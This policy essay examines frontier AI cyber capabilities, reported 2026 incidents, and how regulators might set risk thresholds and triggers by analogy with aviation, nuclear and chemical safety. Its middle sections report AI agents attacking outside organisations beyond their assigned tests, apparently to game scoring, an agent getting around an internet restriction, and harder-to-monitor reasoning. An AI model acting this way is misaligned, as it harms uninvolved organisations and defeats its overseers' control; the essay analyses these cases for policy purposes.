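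In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI's test networks had no defenders, and the tests did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Sceptics could fairly reply that these networks were nothing like a well-run company's.

### The harder test

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much stronger protection. Security specialists helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the builders had deliberately left a way into the April range but did not do so in Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

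GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took the five hours cited in headlines.

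The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automatic protection ran on the simulated computers, but nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies use. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they still had no login details. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether they could have got in from outside.

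In other ways the test may understate what the models can do. A larger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve the results, which AISI described as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Both can be true because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as he pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

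### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) calls it the company's first model to reach that level, a threshold at which stated safeguards become due. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

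Outside testers were slightly more cautious. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Astra completed all of its network attack tasks but only 52% of its tasks on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The weaker evasion result matters because Zero Energy had nobody to evade. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. On Irregular's evidence alone, the Critical rating looks precautionary, although OpenAI also ran its own tests.

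Ordinary customers don't get the model that AISI tested. OpenAI reports that the released Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may stop an attacker before the tenth try because it watches for suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them.

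These protections depend on the developer keeping the weights private. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that models with published weights trail the frontier by four to six months, and he expects models as capable as Astra to be available for download during 2027. The forecast could be wrong, since AISI warned after an earlier comparison that the gap did not predict whether models with published weights would match the latest jumps in capability. If he is right, the safeguards on Astra will have given defenders some months to prepare.

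### Attacks on real organisations

Criminals and hostile states already use AI in cyberattacks. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine automated tools built to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

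Some evidence supports the sceptics, who see cyberattacks as ordinary security failures. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames outdated technology and years of neglected basic protection. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including fraudulent emails and misuse of valid accounts.

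But marginal risk can rise even if attackers learn nothing new. Suppose one organisation in 500 uses a default password. An attacker who checks 100 organisations a month by hand will find one about every five months, while an attacker whose software checks 10,000 will find 20 a month. The NCSC says AI has increased attackers' speed, scale and persistence and reduced their costs. Better basic security would prevent many of these attacks, but the organisations that need it most have put it off for years.

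Single attacks rarely show how much AI contributed. In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down for days after a cyberattack, although it kept paying pensions and benefits. It has found no evidence that customer data was lost. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham confirmed that the attackers used AI but did not say how. They might have used it to write a few emails or to run the whole operation.

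Defenders can use the same models. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that earlier automated hacking tools also helped attackers at first, until serious defenders made them part of routine testing, and predicts the same for AI. AISI reports that recent models have already made defenders much better at finding flaws. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and some old systems can't be repaired. The NCSC wants companies to fix flaws within hours rather than days. It says AI will in time be the best defence against such attacks but still needs to mature, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The danger may therefore be greatest in the next few years, even if defenders eventually prevail.

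One can no longer credibly claim that current models lack dangerous cyber capabilities. However, nobody has publicly shown a model defeating a competent security team, and none of these attacks is known to have caused harm on the scale of a major chemical or nuclear accident. A model could soon be shown defeating such a team, because the lack of a demonstration partly reflects what AISI has not yet tested, and AISI badly underestimated how quickly a model would solve Zero Energy.

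### Models that went beyond their task

In the cases above, people chose the targets. In others, AI agents attacked outsiders without their operators' permission.

In the largest known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their cyber abilities. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most of the activity seemed aimed at finding out how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

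According to OpenAI's August report, the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a separate accident at AISI, in which Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations". AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and they used it against outsiders in a small number of runs.

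OpenAI gives a less alarming account of its model's part in the AISI case. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left exposed, and it opened accounts with outside services. It also made a server in the test environment reachable from the internet, but the setup did not work, and OpenAI found no evidence that it affected a real system.

These cases show that models can act against their operators' intentions in real conditions, and in the Hugging Face case the operator failed to notice for days. But none of the accounts describes mass casualties or a model that stayed beyond human control.

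### How often models overstep

A few dramatic incidents do not show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI ran Astra on 54,218 simulated programming tasks and, according to Socket, recorded 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce more than 600 flags a day. If a company halved the rate but tripled the number of tasks, the number of incidents would still rise by half.

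A UK government test was less reassuring. In September AISI reported that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, had completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be right, because AISI used hacking tasks while the other test used ordinary programming work. AISI counted completed attacks, so part of the increase may be due to Astra succeeding where the older model would have tried and failed. If so, the danger would fall only if models' behaviour improved faster than their ability.

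Developers also rely on seeing what their agents do. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's activity, including the reasoning it writes out as it works. But Patience reports that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, this reasoning has become harder to monitor for signs of misbehaviour.

### Whether a near miss counts as evidence

Aviation and nuclear regulators treat events as evidence even when no one has died. In 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which crews can report such errors.

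The nuclear industry had a similar experience. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. In 1979 much the same sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also estimates how close a notable event came to damaging the reactor core. Its analysts calculate the chance of core damage based on which safety systems still worked and how likely those were to fail. They call the event a "precursor" if that chance was at least one in a million, and a "significant precursor" if it was at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Nobody was hurt, but the NRC put the chance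 of core damage at about six in 1,000.

By the same reasoning, the Hugging Face attack counts as evidence, because the barriers meant to isolate the agents failed and OpenAI did not notice in time. But nobody can do the NRC's calculation for it. Nuclear engineers know how a core melts and have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. For AI, people disagree about how a break-in could lead to thousands of deaths, and nobody has reliable failure rates for the barriers that might prevent them. The incidents are strong evidence that developers' controls fail, but much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

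Aviation regulators can also compare incidents with the number of flights. Outsiders don't know how many agents AI companies run or how many incidents the companies have missed, so a rise in reported incidents might come from more misbehaviour, more agents or more honest reporting.

### Misconfigured tests

Sceptics can argue that these incidents show only careless testing. Testers told agents to attack computers, in some cases with safeguards off, and left a route to the real internet. The agents then took their assigned task too far. On this view, the remedy is the kind of isolation that security researchers already use for computer viruses. AISI's response lends this view some support. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring runs in real time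 and redesigned its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

A configuration error explains how an agent could reach an outside system, but not why the agent attacked it. A security consultant who was hired to attack a practice network and found an open connection to another company would be expected to stop there. Accidents that involve human error are also still relevant to regulation. Poorly managed procedures contributed to the Seveso disaster, and Europe responded with rules about procedures. Millions of customers will presumably make more configuration mistakes than the specialists at AISI and the leading AI companies.

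Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case either. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run, and the consequences seem to have been trivial.

Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that nothing in these incidents shows a model with lasting aims of its own. METR found that the Hugging Face attack was mostly about the scoring, which suggests that the agents were pursuing a good test result by forbidden means. The victim of a break-in suffers the same damage either way, but the agents' aims affect how far one can extrapolate from these incidents. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task may stop when the task ends, whereas one trying to avoid being shut down would be much harder to contain.

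Loss of control has therefore been observed and is no longer purely speculative. Models have taken unauthorised actions on real systems, and at least one developer took days to find out. Sceptics are still right that nobody has observed the catastrophic form, in which people permanently lose control of a model or it kills on a large scale. The 2026 incidents do not show how likely that is.

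## How much risk is acceptable, and what should trigger the rules

Legislators can write rules for frontier models without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. They need a trigger, which determines which models the rules cover, and a risk threshold, which is the highest estimated risk a regulator will accept from those models.

People easily confuse the threshold that triggers the rules with the limit of acceptable risk. Ten tonnes of chlorine bring a warehouse under Seveso III, the EU directive on industrial accidents. That quantity gives the authority a reason to look at the site, but whether the site may operate depends on its safety measures.

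### Limits in aviation, industry and nuclear power

Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current American guidance on aircraft systems, a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should occur on the order of once in a billion flight-hours or less often. For a failure that would kill or seriously injure only a few passengers, the figure is once in ten million flight-hours.

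Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one per ten million flight-hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

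The FAA treats the figure as a guideline and says that a calculation alone is generally not enough. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, whatever the probability of that failure. But this rule works only if someone correctly judges which failures would be catastrophic. Boeing rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's new software as less than catastrophic, so it could let the software rely on a single sensor.

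In its 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets the upper limit on a person's yearly risk of death at one in 10,000 for members of the public and one in 1,000 for workers. HSE regards any higher risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. When the risk is below one in a million, it usually requires nothing more unless a reasonable precaution is available.

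Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of another one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a chlorine store exposes each of 200 neighbours to a one in 100,000 chance of death a year, or 0.002 expected deaths a year in total. If the regulator values preventing a death at €5 million, removing the risk is worth €10,000 a year. A gas-tight room that costs €25,000 a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the regulator could still insist on it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is not obviously grossly disproportionate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that critics call this duty vague and say it makes firms too cautious and stifles innovation.

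The upper limits seldom affect decisions, because the risks in most British industries are well below them. In 1999–2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work. Regulators may still need to act when the average risk is low. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, below HSE's lower limit, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants ran a much higher risk than average.

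HSE took its upper limits from an earlier document on nuclear power stations, published after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor. HSE recalls that many experts thought such numbers too uncertain to calculate and too hard for most people to grasp, but it published them because it believed the public ought to have an accurate account of the risk. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, applies the same figures of one in 10,000 and one in a million to the public's risk from a plant. The principles behind these limits are being revised, and a draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is out for consultation.

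### The benzene decision

American workplace law uses a test instead of such a figure. The U.S. Supreme Court set the test in 1980, in a case about benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise. ELR's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), a law reporter's summary of the case, calls the evidence of harm even at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best".

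The court struck down the new limit, holding that Congress had wanted to eliminate significant harm, not to make workplaces absolutely safe. According to the leading opinion, OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" posed a significant risk to health.

The harm itself does not have to be more likely than not. In the opinion's examples, a one in a billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in 1,000 chance of dying from breathing petrol fumes significant. The test in the January 2026 House draft on chemicals looks much harder to meet, because the risk would have to be more likely than not to occur.

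Even so, the benzene test is hard to meet when evidence is thin. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the government found too little evidence of significant risk in 1985 to tighten the rules on cottonseed dust, although all the medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance. An agency could not meet this test for AI and biological weapons with the 2025 laboratory experiment, which was too small to distinguish a doubling of beginners' success from no effect. Agencies can collect more evidence, and OSHA did lower the benzene limit to 1 part per million in 1987, but workers breathed the higher level for seven more years. Such a delay would be much harder to defend if the harm were an epidemic.

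### An invented epidemic

If a model raised the yearly chance of an epidemic killing a million people by a hypothetical 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. Spread over 8.2 billion people, that is a risk of about 1.2 in 10 million for each person. This is roughly an eighth of the level that HSE treats as broadly acceptable, so the model's risk is negligible by this measure.

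HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes to treat the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. The invented model's risk of one in 1,000 is five times that limit, and this comparison counts a million deaths the same as 50. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be one in 100 million a year for a million deaths, and the model's risk would be 100,000 times the limit.

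The two measures give different results because the individual one divides the harm by everyone exposed. That makes sense for a chlorine store, where the risk falls on a few hundred neighbours and the regulator wants to know whether any of them bears too much of it. But an epidemic exposes everyone, and almost any harm looks small when divided by the world's population. A product that killed 8,000 people every year would still pass a limit of one in a million. At $10 million per death prevented, which is in the range that American agencies use, it would be worth spending up to $10 billion a year to remove the invented model's risk.

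The societal measure therefore suits weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The individual measure is better for harms to particular people, such as teenagers who spend hours a day with a chatbot, provided the regulator calculates the risk for those teenagers rather than averaging it over all users.

A disaster that kills a million people also overwhelms hospitals and governments, and nobody gets to learn from a smaller one first. These are reasons for a special limit on disasters, even if a thousand deaths matter equally whether they come together or one at a time. British guidance partly accepts this reasoning. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which covers the sites under Britain's version of the Seveso rules, the judgement of whether a precaution costs too much should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

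However, the societal criterion has limited force in practice. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, but that companies should voluntarily take cheap or reasonably priced measures. HSE also says that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. It comes from the risk at a cluster of plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. "Five times too high" is therefore a comparison with the risk Britain tolerated there, and no law requires an AI model to meet the criterion.

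Other countries have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances is one in 10,000, while Switzerland's for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion. The invented model would exceed even the British limit by a factor of ten.

This leaves out the model's benefits. If the model also helped doctors save 5,000 lives a year, a cost-benefit analyst would approve it, but under a fixed upper limit on risk those lives would make no difference. Regulators could set a higher limit for more beneficial technologies. Shipping regulators based their acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits on aviation, and measured benefits by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such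 as scientific discoveries.

### Why nobody can supply the number

The invented example starts from a figure that nobody can produce for a real model. Koessler and colleagues explain that there are few past incidents to count and that researchers understand poorly how models work and why they fail. They add that the relevant knowledge is divided, because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them.

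An analyst can try to break the problem into quantities such as how many groups attempt an attack each year and how likely they are to find a workable plan, get the materials, make the pathogen and release it successfully. Suppose experts know each of these five quantities only to within a factor of three in either direction. If their errors are independent and partly cancel, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way. With an estimate of one in 1,000 a year, the true risk could then be anywhere from one in 85 to one in 12,000, a range that includes HSE's limit of one in 5,000. If all the errors are in the same direction, the estimate could be off by a factor of 243.

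*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) concludes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range and no clear threshold, so it recommends a margin of safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on method, and says that developers' safety practices often fit badly with established risk management.

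Better methods may narrow the range. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes with a probability attached to each link. When there is new evidence about one cause, the analyst changes that probability and recalculates the rest. The paper tries the method on phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. Phishing is so common that there is plenty of data to correct a bad estimate, but a network for an AI-assisted epidemic, which has never happened, would rest mostly on opinion.

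Aviation offers a way to regulate without the number. Nobody can test every state of a complex flight computer, so the FAA lets manufacturers rely on disciplined development, with stricter checks where a failure could do more harm. It also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not rely on a model's trained refusals alone, and a filter built from the same model might not count as a second barrier, because one trick could defeat both. The development process is harder to apply to AI, because aircraft engineers check software against written requirements, and no such document describes how a frontier model should respond to every request.

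### What experts and company heads say

Researchers and company heads have given estimates of AI risk much higher than any of these limits. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" is among the highest from a company head. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate for the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%.

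Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared such statements with nuclear power, where he puts the acceptable chance of a meltdown at about one in a million a year. Comparing the two requires a yearly figure, and Amodei's 25% has no stated period. If it covers the next 20 years, it comes to about 1.4% a year, or 14,000 times Russell's figure for a reactor. This understates the gap in one respect, because a meltdown is far less bad than the end of humanity; the one at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time.

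But the reactor's figure comes from an engineering calculation, while Amodei's is a personal judgement about the whole future of a technology. Even the engineering figures may be unreliable. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although many of the reactors were older designs.

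Russell's comparison is a good argument that the heads of AI companies would not be allowed to run a reactor on the odds they quote. A regulator can't use it to decide whether to approve a particular model, because that would require an estimate of how much the model adds to the risk, and nobody in these surveys was asked for one.

### The risk that developers accept

AI companies already decide how much risk is acceptable each time they release a model, but they do not say how much they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found that none stated the highest probability they would tolerate for a harm of a given severity.

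Some companies' policies do state the severity. xAI's mentions more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's figures are at least ten times higher for casualties and a hundred times higher for damage. Neither policy limits the risk without also stating a probability, because a company could accept a one in ten chance of such a disaster or a one in ten million chance and comply with its policy either way.

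Stelling and colleagues gave the 12 policies scores between 8% and 34%. They work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and they used criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear power, so low scores for a young industry are not surprising. They also judged the companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. But anyone who reads the policies can confirm that the probabilities are missing.

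Koessler and colleagues think that companies should set a risk threshold in advance, because a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. But a fixed threshold also tempts the company to produce a low risk estimate. Regulators could ask separate outside experts to estimate each step of an attack, so that no single expert controls the result. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model requires specified safeguards, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think that governments have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

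### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Blocking a model that is no more dangerous than what people can already get loses the model's benefits without reducing risk. This is the reason for looking at marginal risk, the risk that a model adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) made the idea prominent in AI policy. Critics of published model weights had often shown that a model could give dangerous information, but had not checked whether a web search could give it too. Kapoor and colleagues asked for evidence of how much risk a model adds to that from existing technology, after allowing for current defences. They found that research so far did not provide this evidence for most kinds of misuse.

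The added risk has to be measured as an absolute amount. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

The result also depends on the baseline. In 2024 the natural choice was the internet without AI. By 2026 attackers could also use last year's models, so a developer can compare its new model with its own previous one, with rivals' models or with a world without AI models. Several developers have chosen rivals' models. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that let the company take competitors' conduct into account. In a policy it has since rewritten, Anthropic said it might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer released a model with a dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.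 Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. For example, suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 0.1%, and every company may release a model that adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to the risk from the models already out. The first release raises the chance to 0.15%. A rival measures from there and raises it to 0.2%. After ten such releases the chance is 0.6%, six times what it was, though every company has kept to its limit. Koessler and colleagues describe an even worse version, in which companies measure against the models they expect their rivals to release, so each behaves recklessly because it assumes the others will.

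A regulator could fix the baseline at a date such as the start of 2024. But conditions at that date would get harder to reconstruct every year, and a small company might lose permission for a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download.

It seems better to assess marginal and total risk separately. Whether blocking one model would help depends on what else is available, including rivals' models. Whether the industry as a whole is safe enough depends on the total risk, which someone other than the individual companies has to monitor. American space regulators have done something similar on a small scale. They used to allow a risk of about 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A government could likewise set a limit on the total risk from frontier AI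 and tighten every company's safeguards as the estimated risk approached it. Again, nobody can make that estimate with much confidence, but a rough total is more useful than assessing each small addition without adding them up.

### Training compute as a trigger

A trigger is meant to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, so it need not measure risk accurately. The most common trigger for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law on frontier developers also uses 10²⁶.

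A developer can work out the figure before training starts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion fragments would exceed it.

This resembles the sum that a chemical site does under Seveso III, but tonnage is a much better trigger than compute. A larger tank of chlorine can poison more people, whereas computing operations are harmless in themselves and matter only because they tend to make a model more capable. Chlorine is also as poisonous now as it was in 1982, but the compute needed for a given capability can fall. If better methods halve it every year, then after four years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using a sixteenth as many. Legislators would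 then have to either lower the threshold to keep covering that capability, which would bring in more and more companies, or raise it to cover only the frontier, which would leave the older capability unregulated.

A compute threshold also misses small models built for biology and improvements made after training, such as better tools or more time to reason. A developer can avoid triggering the rules by stopping training just below the threshold, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one.

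### Capability, revenue and foreseeable harm

A trigger based on what a model can do is more closely tied to the danger. Jackson and colleagues compare developers' thresholds for cyberattack and find no set that everyone accepts as authoritative. Microsoft's "High" level requires "meaningful uplift" for someone of low to medium skill. Magic, a small developer, sets more precise conditions, one of which is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws or break into critical infrastructure. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's.

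Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, which is too late if the danger arises during training. Tests can also miss abilities, and a model might conceal them. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can test half-heartedly or decide that the help the model gave was not "meaningful". Capability is also a poor guide to how many people would misuse the model. Koessler and colleagues think companies have focused too much on whether a model could cause a disaster and too little on how likely that is. They think this can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may strengthen its defences.

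Some American proposals also use the developer's revenue as a trigger. California's fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares small companies the paperwork. Revenue is easy to check but has almost nothing to do with hazard. Seveso III has no revenue exemption, so even a tiny firm with 25 tonnes of chlorine is in the upper tier. A revenue test also exempts the companies least able to pay for the harm they cause, where the case for rules in advance is strongest. It misses models that a developer gives away or uses only internally, and a developer can avoid it by putting its model in a subsidiary that earns nothing, unless the law counts affiliated companies together.

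The remaining option is to trigger the rules by the size of the foreseeable harm, as Anthropic's draft bill does. This addresses what people fear, but it requires the authority to predict the disaster, which is what people disagree about. It also gives developers a reason to test less, because a developer that runs fewer tests can foresee less harm. Such a trigger is safe only if another rule already requires developers to test for these harms.

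| Trigger | When it is known | What it misses | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnage of a chemical | Before delivery | Small amounts in the wrong hands; chemicals in transit | Keep stocks just below the threshold |
| Training compute | Before training | Small specialised models; gains after training | Stop just short; train on a larger model's answers |
| Capability | After testing | Abilities that tests fail to find; number of likely attackers | Test weakly; read vague terms generously |
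| Revenue | At the end of the year | Small developers; free and internal models | Use a separate company |
| Foreseeable harm | Once someone can predict it | Surprises | Avoid looking for danger |

Because these triggers fail in different ways, a law can use them in sequence. Koessler et al. and Raman et al. both treat compute as a first filter. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to test them, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. A company that stopped just short of the threshold would escape the tests, so the threshold has to be low enough that models below it are probably harmless. A threshold that low would cover many companies, so the first duties have to be light enough for them to bear.

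Specialised models need their own threshold. Biden's order set one at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Seveso III likewise varies its thresholds by chemical, with a much higher one for methanol than for methyl isocyanate.

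## Regulating before harm has been observed

Some legislators do not want a trigger for AI rules yet. They regard the worst harms from AI as speculative and would rather wait until one has been observed.

### What "speculative" can mean

A speculative risk may be one that has never come true, has little evidence behind it, or lies far in the future. A risk can be speculative in one of these senses but not the others.

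There is no known case of a model taking over a hospital's network on its own and endangering patients. But the evidence for this risk is good, because an existing model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reliably took over a hardened test network.

There is hardly any public evidence on whether a chatbot can help an untrained person make a nerve agent at home. If chatbots can do this, models already on sale probably can, so the risk would be a present one.

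Permanent loss of control over a system far more capable than today's may be decades away, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission, which is some evidence that it could happen.

The fact that nobody has observed a harm is a weak reason to ignore it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. But physicists can make that prediction from well-tested theory, which AI researchers don't have. A lack of evidence is a more serious objection to regulating, unless the evidence is missing because nobody has looked for it. How far away a danger is mainly affects when to regulate. If a danger is 20 years away and a law takes two years to pass, waiting does little harm, but people disagree about how far away the worst dangers are.

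### Weak and strong precaution

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. In the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments applied it to serious or irreversible environmental damage, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) calls the weak form a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn. Even so, a legislator who accepts it can't reject compulsory audits of frontier models merely because nobody has proved that a model can cause an epidemic.

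In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials and activists drew up in 1998, does not go that far, but it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein also quotes an environmental campaigner who told the US Senate that nobody should carry out an activity with a significant but uncertain risk until science shows that the damage will not occur. Under that rule, a developer could not release a frontier model today, because nobody knows how to prove that one is safe.

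Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on a model that might help a poisoner could also delay a vaccine, and deaths from that delay matter as much as deaths from poisoning. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice what they might lose by adopting a new technology more readily than what they lose by going without it.

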